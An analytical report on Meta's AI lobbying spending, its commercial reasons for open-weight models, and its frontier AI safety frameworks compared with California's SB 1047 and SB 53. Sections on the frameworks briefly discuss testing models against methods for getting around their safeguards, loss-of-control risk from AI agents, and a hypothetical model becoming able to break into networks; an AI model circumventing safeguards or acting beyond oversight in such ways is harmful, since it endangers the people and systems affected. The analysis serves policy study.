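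Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million* (2026) also puts Meta's spending at €10 million, up 135% since 2020. It describes this as spending in 2026, but the figure must come from an earlier year because the ranking was published before 2026 ended.

The EU publishes who met whom and about what. AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, and Meta held more meetings with members of the European Parliament than any other company, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). A researcher could therefore count Meta's meetings about AI in Brussels, which isn't possible in Washington, but the count wouldn't distinguish a short call from a long negotiation.

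### Meta's totals and its rivals'

| Period | Meta's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2022 | About $19.2 million |
| 2023 | About $19.3 million |
| 2024 | About $24.4 million |
| 2025 | $26.3 million |
| January to September 2026 | About $19 million |

Meta's 2025 total was the highest of any company in any industry, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Amazon spent $17.9 million and Microsoft $9.4 million. The same article gives $13.1 million for Alphabet, Google's parent. Issue One, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, gives $16.6 million for Alphabet in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories*. The two counts probably treat subsidiaries or outside firms differently. Issue One puts Nvidia at $4.95 million and OpenAI at $2.99 million.

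The 2026 figure is the sum of three quarters. Meta reported spending $7.08 million in the first quarter, nearly $6 million in the second (Issue One, *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, 2026) and $5.9 million in the third (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). It spent $6.5 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again*, 2026), which leaves about $19.8 million for the first nine months of that year. Meta's federal lobbying spending was therefore about 4% lower in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. During 2026, Congress took up two major AI bills and the White House drew up its testing programme.

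Meta's spending total can change for reasons unrelated to policy, so a lower total doesn't mean Meta cared less about AI. When Meta reported a record $7.6 million for the first quarter of 2024, up 64% on the quarter before, it said the rise was largely due to pay for its lobbying team, according to TechYes (2024). Multiplying its first-quarter 2026 spending by four would give $28 million, well above the actual pace, because that quarter was the most expensive so far that year.

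In the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent slightly more on lobbying than Nvidia ($2.15 million), Anthropic ($2.11 million) and OpenAI ($1.53 million) combined. Apple spent a record $3.1 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). But nearly everything Anthropic and OpenAI lobby on is related to AI, which is clearly not true of Meta, so Meta could easily have spent less than Anthropic on AI lobbying despite its larger total.

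### Estimating the AI share of one filing

Meta's $7.08 million report for the first quarter of 2026, as republished by the data company Quiver Quantitative (2026), shows how little the form reveals about AI. The text falls into ten blocks, which seem to correspond to ten issue areas:

- security, elections and content
- internet policy and privacy
- tax
- trade
- technology
- undersea cables
- civil and human rights
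- encryption, data flows and liability
- visas for skilled workers
- energy

AI appears by name only in the technology block, which lists "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence", "issues related to AI Wearables" and six bills with AI in their names: the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the SANDBOX Act (waivers from federal rules for AI companies), the GAIN AI Act (chip exports), the AWARE Act (education about AI), the AI for Main Street Act and the AI Fraud Accountability Act. The filing doesn't mention open models or the preemption of state AI laws, but Meta may have raised both, since "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence" is broad enough to include them.

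The filings establish only that AI's share of the spending was more than 0% and less than 100%. Meta listed AI, taxes and visas, so it must have done some work on each. Any narrower range needs an assumption about how Meta divided its money.

The simplest assumption is that every entry cost the same. The filing has about 85 entries, counting a bill's House and Senate versions together, and eight of them name AI:

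8 ÷ 85 × $7.08 million ≈ $670,000

Of the 39 numbered bills, six name AI, which gives an estimate of $1.1 million. Four more deal with AI without naming it: the RISE Act (liability of AI developers), the NO FAKES Act (digital replicas of people), the SAFE BOTs Act (chatbots used by minors) and the TAKE IT DOWN Act (intimate images, including AI-generated ones). Including them raises the estimate to $1.8 million. But only three of the 39 bills, those on whistleblowers, waivers and liability, directly concern the duties of AI developers, and they would account for $540,000.

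Counts of lobbyists suggest an even higher share, with about a third of Meta's lobbyists working on AI. Transformer's *Meet Meta's AI lobbying army* identified 30 people lobbying on AI for Meta in an earlier quarter, half of them employees and half from outside firms. Issue One counted 89 Meta lobbyists in 2025. The two counts cover different periods, so the share is only a rough estimate.

| Method | AI count | Share | Implied sum |
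|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum for each issue area, then for each entry within it | 8 of 58 entries, in 1 of 10 areas | 1.4% | $98,000 |
| Bills on AI developers' duties | 3 of 39 | 8% | $540,000 |
| All entries | 8 of 85 | 9% | $670,000 |
| Bills with AI in the name | 6 of 39 | 15% | $1.1 million |
| Bills dealing with AI | 10 of 39 | 26% | $1.8 million |
| Lobbyists | 30 of 89 | 34% | $2.4 million |

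All six estimates use the same $7.08 million, but the highest, $2.4 million, is about 24 times the lowest, $98,000. These are reasonable working bounds, although the true figure could be outside them. If the highest share also held in the third quarter, Meta spent about $2 million on AI in those three months, slightly less than Anthropic's total.

Another problem with counting bills is that the total depends on how Congress divides legislation. More than a dozen of the 39 bills concern children. If Congress had merged twelve of those into one, the share of bills with AI in their names would have risen from 15% to 21% with no change in Meta's spending on AI.

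Meta itself may not have a better figure for how much it spends lobbying on each subject. In reply to a letter about its lobbying on tax breaks for research, it told senators that it "does not predetermine how much time to spend on particular issues". It may still record that time afterwards, and it has to estimate its lobbying costs to fill in the disclosure form, but the law doesn't require it to divide them by subject.

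### Published estimates

Congress.wiki's *Meta Platforms, Inc. and Various Subsidiaries* ranks Meta's issues by dividing each filing's total evenly among them. The lowest estimate in the table relies on the same assumption, which is weak. Visas, with one entry, would get a tenth of the money ($708,000), as would the technology area, with 58 entries that include AI, child safety and encryption. The site's short description of Meta's lobbying mentions tax, privacy and competition but not AI, as one would probably expect from a method that gives AI so little weight.

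Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026), by contrast, overstates AI lobbying. The group counted a lobbyist as working on AI if a disclosure mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres, and found more than 3,500 such lobbyists in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The count is a good measure of how widely AI has spread as a subject but a much weaker measure of effort, because someone who spent an hour on AI counts as much as someone who worked on nothing else. By this method, every Meta lobbyist listed under technology would count as an AI lobbyist, even one who worked only on children's accounts.

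Transformer's count has a similar weakness. It also reports that Meta paid the outside firms $315,000 in the quarter, but these firms could have worked on other subjects too. Sometimes the subject itself is unclear, as with the $120,000 Meta paid Bill McGinley, a former lawyer for the Department of Government Efficiency, in the second half of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Hires Former DOGE, Trump Election Lawyer as Lobbyist* (2026) quotes his description of the work as "issues related to technology companies and international trade negotiations and agreements", which could cover AI chips, digital taxes or both.

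### Spending outside the lobbying records

Much of Meta's advocacy goes through channels that these reports leave out or don't identify. Meta lists well over a hundred associations it belonged to in 2025 but doesn't say how much it paid each in dues. CCIA, TechNet and NetChoice file their own federal lobbying reports, but those reports don't show which member paid for which campaign. Meta may include the lobbying part of its dues in its own total, but the LD-2 has no separate line for it.

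Meta's grants to advocacy groups such as the American Edge Project are harder to trace, and so is its research funding. Meta lists Brookings, the Mercatus Center and the Center for a New American Security among the groups it has worked with, but doesn't say whether it paid them or for what, so a group's presence on the list is not evidence that Meta bought its research.

The federal definition of lobbying usually excludes advertising to the public unless a company reports under the tax code. Executives who spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying don't have to be named, so Zuckerberg's dinner with Trump in November 2024 would appear at most as a small part of a quarterly total, even though a short conversation between them could matter more than a year's work by a junior lobbyist.

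### Comparing the channels without adding them

These figures can't be meaningfully added together, partly because they cover different periods. Watchdog groups can also get the period wrong. Issue One reports $41.8 million in lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations, but dates it to April to June in one place and January to June in another. Only the six-month period fits the group's own average of about $230,000 a day.

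It is also easy to count the same money twice. A company's federal total should already include what it paid outside firms, so McGinley's $120,000 should not be added to Meta's total. Quiver Quantitative lists two Meta filings for the second quarter of 2025, for $5.96 million and $5.77 million. One probably amends the other, and adding them would nearly double the quarter's total. The European groups' list of the ten biggest spenders includes both large technology companies and Digital Europe, a trade association, so any dues those companies paid it and reported as lobbying costs could be counted twice.

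Something similar may explain a figure in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). POGO, a watchdog group, puts third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, while the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods. Those methods make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the companies' reports. POGO may have added fees that outside firms reported separately.

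| Channel | Source | Latest figure for Meta | Can AI be separated out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying | LD-2 reports | $5.9 million, July to September 2026 | Not the money; subjects and bills only |
| California lobbying | Secretary of state | About $1.04 million, January to September 2025 | Not the money; bills only |
| EU lobbying | Transparency Register | About €10 million a year | Not the money; meetings by topic |
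| Lobbying in other states | Separate state filings | No national total | Sometimes by bill |
| Super PACs | IRS and state election filings | $40 million left with the two largest after refunds | No |
| Trade association dues | Meta's list of memberships | None published | No |
| Grants to advocacy groups | Recipients' tax returns and press reports | $38 million traced to American Edge, 2020 to 2021 | No |
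| Research funding | Scattered disclosures by recipients | No total | Only project by project |
| Advertising | Advertising libraries and some state filings | No total | Only advertisement by advertisement |
| Executives' meetings | EU meeting records; no full US equivalent | 223 high-level Commission meetings listed by November 2024, including those with lobbyists | In the EU, by topic |

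## Commercial reasons for Meta to favour open models and light regulation

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026 according to PPC Land, so it can afford to give away software that other companies sell. Zuckerberg made the same point in his July 2024 letter, which has a section on why openness is good for Meta's business. By October 2026 Meta was also selling access to closed models, and some of the letter's reasons for openness had weakened.

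### Cheap models and the demand for advertising

Two products are complements when a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as cheap printers help sell ink. AI models complement advertising because they let a small shop make an advert it couldn't have afforded to buy from an agency, and help people make the posts and videos that Meta puts adverts between.

Suppose 1,000 shops are considering a monthly package of an AI tool for making adverts and $200 of advertising space on Instagram. The most each shop would pay is spread evenly between nothing and $500. If the tool costs $50, the package costs $250 and 500 shops buy it. If the tool is free, the package costs $200 and 600 shops buy it.

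| Who supplies the tool | Price of the tool | Shops that buy | Meta's monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival, for a fee | $50 | 500 | $100,000 |
| Anyone, for free | $0 | 600 | $120,000 |
| Meta, for a fee | $50 | 500 | $125,000 |

Meta gains $20,000 a month if a free tool replaces the rival's. It would gain slightly more by charging for a tool of its own, if it had one that shops would pay for. But if the advertising cost $250, Meta would do best to give the tool away. In general, the complement argument is strongest for a model that Meta couldn't sell anyway, because a rival's is better or because somebody already gives away one just as good.

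One percent of Meta's quarterly advertising revenue is about $594 million. The discounts listed in DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* imply a standard price of $4.25 per million output tokens for that model. At that price, Meta would have to sell about 140 trillion output tokens a quarter to earn $594 million, ignoring what it charges for input.

No public evidence shows that open weights have raised Meta's advertising sales at all. Meta's greatest success in this area is Advantage+, a set of tools that automatically choose audiences and budgets for advertisers. PPC Land puts its revenue at an annual rate of more than $75 billion, and it runs on Meta's own servers. A cheap closed model could make adverts cheaper too, but with open weights many companies can run the same model and compete on price, so nobody can easily raise the price later.

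### Help from outside developers

Zuckerberg also argued in his letter that Llama needed other people to build tools for it and make it run efficiently, which they wouldn't do if Meta were its only user. He pointed to PyTorch, AI development software that Meta released and outsiders improved, and to Meta's published data centre designs, which he said had saved the company billions of dollars once suppliers adopted them.

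The chance that outsiders will make models more efficient is a good reason for a company with Meta's costs to favour open models. Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026. At that rate, it would save more than a billion dollars a year if outsiders found a way to do the same work with 1% less equipment. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven programs for running the model, several of them from outside groups, with versions tuned for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia.

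Open release also has a drawback for Meta, which gets no data from people who run its models on their own machines. Meta seems to value that data highly. According to DataNorth, Meta offered developers Muse Spark 1.2 at $0.20 per million output tokens, less than a twentieth of the standard price, if they let it train future models on their prompts and the answers. So a closed model can also get outsiders to help improve Meta's products.

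### A standard that no rival controls

Meta reaches most of its users through phones whose software Apple or Google controls. In the letter, Zuckerberg complained about Apple's fees and rules for developers and about the features Apple had stopped Meta from offering. He didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. If the industry standardised on an open model, no rival could cut Meta off from it.

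AFP's *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reports that Meta now promotes two of Apple's desktop computers as the best way to run Muse Spark Open at home, and that Apple's chief executive praised the model on X. The same weights also run on other companies' chips, so this is only a partial reversal.

The bigger problem with the argument is that Meta can avoid depending on rivals by building a good model, whether or not it publishes the model. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint in October 2026 (*Muse Wonder*) that Meta builds its own models to run the company better and because its products need a particular mix of skills, such as understanding images. A closed model serves both purposes. Publication helps only with the wider aim of having everyone else build on Meta's technology. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, still has that aim. According to TechCentral.ie, he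 expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and considers this a good thing. That view fits a plan to set the world's standard much better than it fits Meta's warnings about China.

### Rivals who sell access, and Meta's share of hosting revenue

A free model also limits what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge for a similar one. Zuckerberg didn't list this as an aim in 2024, but he wrote that selling access to AI models wasn't Meta's business, so publishing Llama didn't undercut its revenue as it would a closed provider's.

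That statement was incomplete. In March 2025 a less redacted court filing became public in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit by a group of authors. It showed that Meta receives a percentage of what companies earn from customers when they host Llama, though it didn't name the companies. Zuckerberg had already told investors in July 2023 that cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon should pay Meta part of their revenue if they resold Llama, and that he didn't expect the sums to be large in the near term. The licence probably gave Meta some leverage, since the very largest companies needed Meta's permission to use the model.

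Meta earned some money directly from Llama, and a law that deterred companies from hosting it would have reduced that income. Outsiders can't tell whether this mattered to Meta without knowing the amounts, but it probably didn't matter much given the company's advertising income.

Meta has since found that it can put pressure on rivals' prices without publishing model weights. It sold access to the closed Muse Spark 1.1 cheaply, and Zuckerberg said other labs' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins", according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. The article notes that Meta, like Google, can subsidise its models from advertising, while other labs depend on fees and subscriptions. Open weights put more lasting pressure on prices because Meta can't withdraw a published model the way it can end a discount.

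### Which legal duties cost an open developer more

Light regulation is worth something to any AI company, but some duties fall much harder on one that publishes its weights.

| Duty | Who bears the greater cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No release if the risk is unreasonable | Open-weight developer | It can't rely on safeguards that users can remove, so it may lose the whole release |
| Liability for modified copies | Open-weight developer | It has no fees from most users to pay for the harm they do |
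| Recall or shutdown of every copy | Open-weight developer | It can't comply at any price |
| Safety plan, audit, whistleblower protection | About equal | The work is the same either way |
| Limits on training data | About equal | Both need the same books and posts |
| Waiting period before release | Often the closed developer | It loses sales every month |

Zuckerberg opposed release delays for the sake of American leadership, but Meta would also lose subscriptions if a waiting period applied to a closed model. A delay would reduce revenue less for a free model, which earns little in its first month.

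A company that cared only about openness would oppose the first three duties in the table and could tolerate the others. Meta's letter against SB 1047 and its mild reaction to SB 53 fit this pattern fairly well. Its requests on training data and release delays don't, because they would help a seller of closed models at least as much as a developer of open ones.

### What Meta published in 2026 and what it kept

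Meta's releases give a better idea of its interests than its essays do.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed | Open models promised for later |
| By August | Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2 | Closed | Paid access |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open | Apache 2.0 licence |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights |
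| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed | Usage fees and subscriptions |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open | Free for many developers, with commercial limits |

Muse Spark, Meta's first model in a year, fell short of its rivals in coding and agentic work (carrying out tasks over many steps), according to *Life After Llama*. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reports that Meta kept the model closed and cited safety. But Zuckerberg wrote on launch day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

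On 10 August Meta promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", and it released them more than nine weeks later under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) makes the connection between the two names clear in its headline. The model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active on each token, and Meta gave it extra safety training before release. Its licence is more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's. Meta says the terms let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that others will have to pay or ask permission.

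By then Meta had released two newer models, the second only three days earlier. If Meta's own comparisons are right, Chinese companies were also giving away models about as good as Muse Spark 1.2, so Meta could hardly have charged much for it for long. This is close to what we would expect from the example of the shops, since Meta sold the scarce model and gave away the one that had close substitutes.

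Meta also needs the money more than it did. Its capital spending rose to $31.08 billion in the second quarter of 2026, from $17.01 billion a year earlier, leaving only $784 million of free cash flow. NDTV Profit's *Meta AI* lists prices for Muse Wonder from 20 cents per million tokens to $200 a month for the full version. Subscriptions could become a lucrative new source of revenue, according to KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI*, and Meta's shares rose about 4% on the day it announced the model.

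Zuckerberg had worried about helping competitors on the July 2025 earnings call, Engadget reported, while Wang gave safety and performance as the reasons for keeping the best models closed. All of these reasons could be true, and the order of the releases doesn't show which ones mattered, because the most commercially valuable model usually also has the most dangerous abilities.

### Whether the advocacy changed with the products

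Between April and August 2026, all of Meta's new language models were closed. Meta still signed the July open letter against premature restrictions, and Zuckerberg publicly opposed a ban on Chinese open models. This suggests that protecting its own releases was not Meta's only reason for defending open weights.

That is weak evidence of conviction. Meta had said it would publish models again, so it still had future releases to protect. It also benefits from other companies' open models, which push down its rivals' prices and give it models to fall back on. And Meta gives up much less by advocating openness than by publishing a model.

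By August 2026, Zuckerberg's main argument had shifted from the safety of open weights to the balance of power, and most of his requests would have helped closed models too. Meta still advocated for open models, but it had broadened its argument to cover closed ones. If it had kept making the 2024 argument unchanged while closing its best model, it would have seemed either very sincere or very careless. Dropping openness as soon as it had something to sell would have been strong evidence that the earlier campaign was purely commercial.

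### The charge that openness suits a company that is behind

Doubters said in July 2024 that Meta had embraced openness because it came late to AI and wanted to "blow open the field" with a free model, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024). Nolan similarly wrote of the August 2026 releases that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that openness would give it a political argument for support from users and the government. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) called the company's AI strategy "struggling" in its headline.

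Meta's conduct in October seems to support the charge. Wang told The Business Times (*Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, 2026) that Muse Wonder was "competitive with the best models out there", and Meta kept the model closed. Outsiders had not yet confirmed the claim, but Meta believed it, which is what matters here.

Being behind competitors only partly explains when Meta opens its models. In July 2024 it published Llama 3.1 405B, which it thought was at the level of the best closed models, and in April 2026 it kept Muse Spark closed despite knowing that the model was behind in coding. If Meta simply opened its models when it was losing, it would have made the opposite decision both times. A change in how Meta expects to make money fits these decisions better, because it had almost nothing to sell in 2024 and was preparing to charge for its models in 2026.

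### Meta's countercharge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves, often at their competitors' expense. Zuckerberg's 2024 letter said that several closed providers consistently lobbied governments against open source because free models hurt their revenue. Yann LeCun had been blunter in October 2023, when he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by name of trying to capture AI regulation. In 2026 Zuckerberg said it was "inherently problematic" to think AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power could be safe.

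Closed labs have a commercial motive to seek restrictions on free models. In the example of the shops, the rival earned $25,000 a month from its $50 tool and nothing once a free one appeared, so a law against the free tool would be worth $25,000 a month to it. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government to help curb large-scale distillation, which would directly protect their prices.

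OpenAI and Anthropic have a more mixed record on open weights than the charge suggests. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, has published open-weight models itself and signed the later version of the 2026 open letter. Anthropic's proposed changes to SB 1047 would have helped open developers too, and it says it doesn't want to ban open-weight models. It does want stronger safety testing, which would suit its business, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong, and a safety-minded regulator with no product to sell could easily propose the same thing.

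Meta could face the same accusation. Zuckerberg supports US export controls on chips, and PPC Land observes that these hold back foreign competitors without reducing Meta's supply.

### Conviction, commercial interest or both

Conviction alone doesn't explain Meta's record well. Two months after Zuckerberg's essay, Meta withheld the weights of its best model, though it sells access to it. If Zuckerberg were driven only by fear of concentrated power, he would surely have published the weights, or at least said when he would.

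Commercial interest explains more, including which models Meta published and roughly when. It explains Muse Spark Open less well, because publishing it let seven other companies sell access to something very close to what Meta had been selling itself. The release could still make commercial sense if the licence gives Meta a share of those companies' revenue, or if Meta gains more from a common standard than it loses in sales. There is no public evidence of a revenue share, and the benefits of a common standard are hard to measure.

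Most likely, Zuckerberg believes in openness and Meta's commercial interests limit how far he can act on that belief. This explanation is a little too convenient, since it could fit almost any decision, but it does predict that Meta will keep publishing good models that are slightly less capable than its best, and will oppose rules against open weights even when it has no release planned.

Whether he is right doesn't depend on his motives. Fight for the Future (2026), which has campaigned to destroy Meta's business model, called his essay self-serving but agreed with him about open source.

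Internal records of the decision on Muse Spark 1.3 would be the most useful evidence for telling these explanations apart, because they would show whether Meta's staff discussed lost sales, dangerous abilities or both. A lawsuit might produce them, as one did for the Llama hosting deals. The terms of the new hosting deals would show how much money Meta gave up in October.

Meta's terms for Muse Wonder offer another test that is easier to check. If Meta forbids customers from training competing models on Wonder's answers, Zuckerberg's defence of distillation applies mainly to other companies' models. Meta's response to the voluntary federal tests, which exempt open weights, may also indicate its motives if Wonder is good enough at hacking to be covered. A company motivated by openness could accept the tests for Wonder and still defend the exemption for open models. If Meta tried to get Wonder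 exempted too, that would suggest it mostly wants lighter rules.

The clearest sign that Meta believes in open models would be publishing its best one while customers would still pay for it. It did something similar with Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, when it had much less to lose.

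## Whether the advocacy fits Meta's own safety framework

In May 2024, around the time of an AI summit in Seoul, Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntarily promising to write a safety plan. A month later it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large developers to write one. Meta kept its promise by publishing its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, and it released a second version in April 2026. Both versions commit Meta to some of what it opposed in California, so they help to show whether it objects to the duties themselves or to a government enforcing them.

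### The framework of February 2025

Meta (2025) starts with six catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to what a model would have to do to cause them. Three are cyber risks: the fully automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, the automated discovery and use of serious flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them, and widespread economic damage from automated scams. The other three are the spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill, the spread of high-impact biological weapons to skilled people, and the development of new biological weapons.

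To meet the criteria, an outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning nobody could already achieve it at that scale or cost with existing tools.

For each catastrophic outcome, Meta writes threat scenarios, which describe an essential part of the path to it. In one, a small group with little training becomes able to carry out complex biological work. Meta lists the abilities a model would need in order to help, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology, and tests for those first. If the model has them, Meta tests whether it "uniquely enables" the scenario, meaning the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

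Very few models could meet that definition. If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would be unique, because an attacker could use the other one. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* commends Meta for keeping its promise but complains that this wording narrows the thresholds. It also criticizes the framework for covering only misuse and ignoring catastrophes that AI agents might cause themselves.

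The risk levels also left a gap. A model was high risk if it gave significant help with a scenario without enabling it, and critical if it uniquely enabled one. A model that enabled a scenario that another model also enabled met neither definition. Meta would presumably have rated it high, but the text did not require this.

If a model reached the critical level, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add new scenarios to the framework and could then lower the model's rating to high. This was partly reasonable, since someone who can grow a pathogen may still be unable to spread it. But it also meant that Meta would respond to a failed test by first looking for reasons to change it.

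### The framework of April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the first version on 7 April 2026, appears to be the version still in force at the end of the year. The levels changed like this:

| Level | Test in 2025 | Response in 2025 | Test in 2026 | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant help with a threat scenario | Release | No substantial contribution to any scenario | Deploy |
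| High | Significant help, without enabling a scenario | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Uniquely enables a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development until Meta finds adequate safeguards | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Develop only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

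Replacing "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" is mostly a change of wording. Under the 2025 text, Meta was already supposed to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, and it could release a moderate-risk model. The change still looks like a retreat, especially because Meta released Muse Spark the next day, and evaluators had been unable to rule out high risk in that model before Meta added safeguards. The change at the critical level matters more, because Meta's default used to be to stop, and now Meta may continue if it considers the risk acceptable.

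In other respects the new version is stricter. A model now "substantially contributes" to a scenario if it is a material factor, so Meta can no longer excuse it because a rival's model is equally dangerous. SB 53 similarly prevents a developer from excusing its model by pointing to another company's. Meta also changed the "net new" criterion, which is now based on what people could do with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. It added loss of control as a third area of risk, which partly addresses the complaint about agents.

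Meta also widened the framework to cover more models. The 2025 glossary included only models that exceeded the most advanced ones, although the introduction also included models that matched them. Under either wording, a dangerous model slightly behind OpenAI's best could have fallen outside the framework. The new version covers any model likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier ones in a catastrophic risk area, and any model trained with at least 10^26 operations. SB 1047 and SB 53 use the same threshold, which is based on a measure Meta criticized to the Commerce Department in 2024.

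Some of the tests now have numbers. In cybersecurity, Meta gives the model simple hacking challenges and measures how often it solves one at least once in ten tries. A model that scores below 75% in every category counts as moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and won't deploy it until it has finished harder tests. If all the challenges in a category are equally difficult, the cutoff corresponds to this chance *p* of success on a single try:

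1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.75, or *p* ≈ 13%

That is a fairly cautious trigger for further testing, but Meta's example for biology is less reassuring. On BioTIER, a test of refusals, a model needs to answer safely at least 80% of the time, but only 40% when testers use typical methods for getting around its safeguards. Meta says it may raise these figures for more capable models.

### How the framework treats open weights

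Meta now promises that before it publishes a model's weights, it will train the model further on dangerous subjects to estimate the most harm it could do. It will also assume that attackers can retrain the model. For a closed model, it assumes that attackers can only send requests, and it takes the model's narrower availability into account.

Meta therefore treats open release as riskier than closed release of the same model in its own framework, at least for misuse. This approach is correct but hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's 2024 claim that open models are safer. Meta could still argue that openness brings wider benefits that a test of one model doesn't measure, such as outside scrutiny or a better balance of power.

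Good refusals and filters may be enough for Meta to release a high-risk model as a closed service, but they would rarely be enough for open release. SB 1047 would have placed almost the same burden on open developers, and Sherman called its obligations unrealistic.

The 2025 text also contained the sentence "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". Meta dropped that statement in 2026 and now lists publishing weights, when the framework allows it, as one of several ways to be transparent.

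### Meta's promises beside the two laws

SB 53 became law, but SB 1047 did not. The last column shows where Meta opposed a legal duty similar to its own promise, and where legislators wanted more than Meta promises.

| Duty | Meta's framework, 2026 | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests before deployment, including retraining for open weights | Assessment before release, with records that let others repeat the tests | Summary of the risks assessed for a new model | Opposed in SB 1047, promised voluntarily |
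| Published plan | Yes, reviewed at least yearly | Yes, with the full copy available to the attorney general | Yes, and the developer must follow it | Opposed in SB 1047, promised voluntarily; both add enforcement |
| Withholding release | If safeguards cannot reduce the risk to moderate | If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Only if the developer's own plan requires it | Opposed in SB 1047, promised voluntarily |
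| Incident reports | "As appropriate", with no deadline | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Both ask for more |
| Outside audit | None required; outside experts "where appropriate" | Every year from 2026 | None; disclosure of outside evaluators' involvement | SB 1047 asked for more |
| Whistleblowers | Internal channels and a promise of no retaliation | Protected reports to the state | Legal protection for employees | Both ask for more |
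| Penalties | None | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation | Both ask for more |

Meta opposed SB 1047 as a whole, but not necessarily every provision. Sherman's letter focused on testing standards, liability and the effect on open developers. There is no sign that Meta objected to publishing a plan, and it called SB 53, which requires one, a positive step.

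The clearest conflict between Meta's advocacy and its framework is over when to withhold a model. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm. Meta now promises to ensure that a model "cannot materially enable" any of the catastrophic outcomes it has defined, given how the model would be deployed. Read literally, this promise is stricter than the bill, which required only reasonable care, not a guarantee. The main difference is that Meta chooses the outcomes and decides whether it has kept the promise.

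Meta's position on testing is easier to excuse. Eight months after Sherman complained about missing benchmarks, Meta committed to much the same kind of testing, but conceded in a footnote that the science was not yet good enough to give definitive numbers for how much a model helps an attacker. Sherman's complaint was therefore compatible with Meta's commitment, but it is weaker now because Meta has since set numerical cutoffs of its own.

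### A model rated just below "high"

Suppose that after retraining and testing, Meta finds that a model solves 72% of the simple hacking challenges in its strongest category within ten tries. That is under the 75% cutoff, so Meta rates the model moderate and publishes the weights. Eight months later, outside programmers release a free tool that helps the model plan attacks and learn from failed attempts. Its score rises to 90%, which by the formula above means its chance on a single try has gone from about 12% to 21%. In harder tests, it then breaks into a realistic corporate network without setting off an alarm, which would put it at the high level.

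Under the 2025 framework, Meta would have tested the model with the tools available at the time, so it had no duty to foresee this tool. It could re-evaluate the model later, when it revised the framework, but did not have to. If the model was rated high risk, Meta was supposed to limit access to a core research team, which it can't do once anyone can download the weights.

The "net new" criterion could have made matters worse. Once the published model and the new tool had made such an attack easy, people could have achieved the outcome with existing tools, so the outcome would no longer have been "net new". Read literally, the framework would then have let Meta publish a second model just as dangerous as the first. Meta might well have rejected that reading, but the 2026 wording rules it out.

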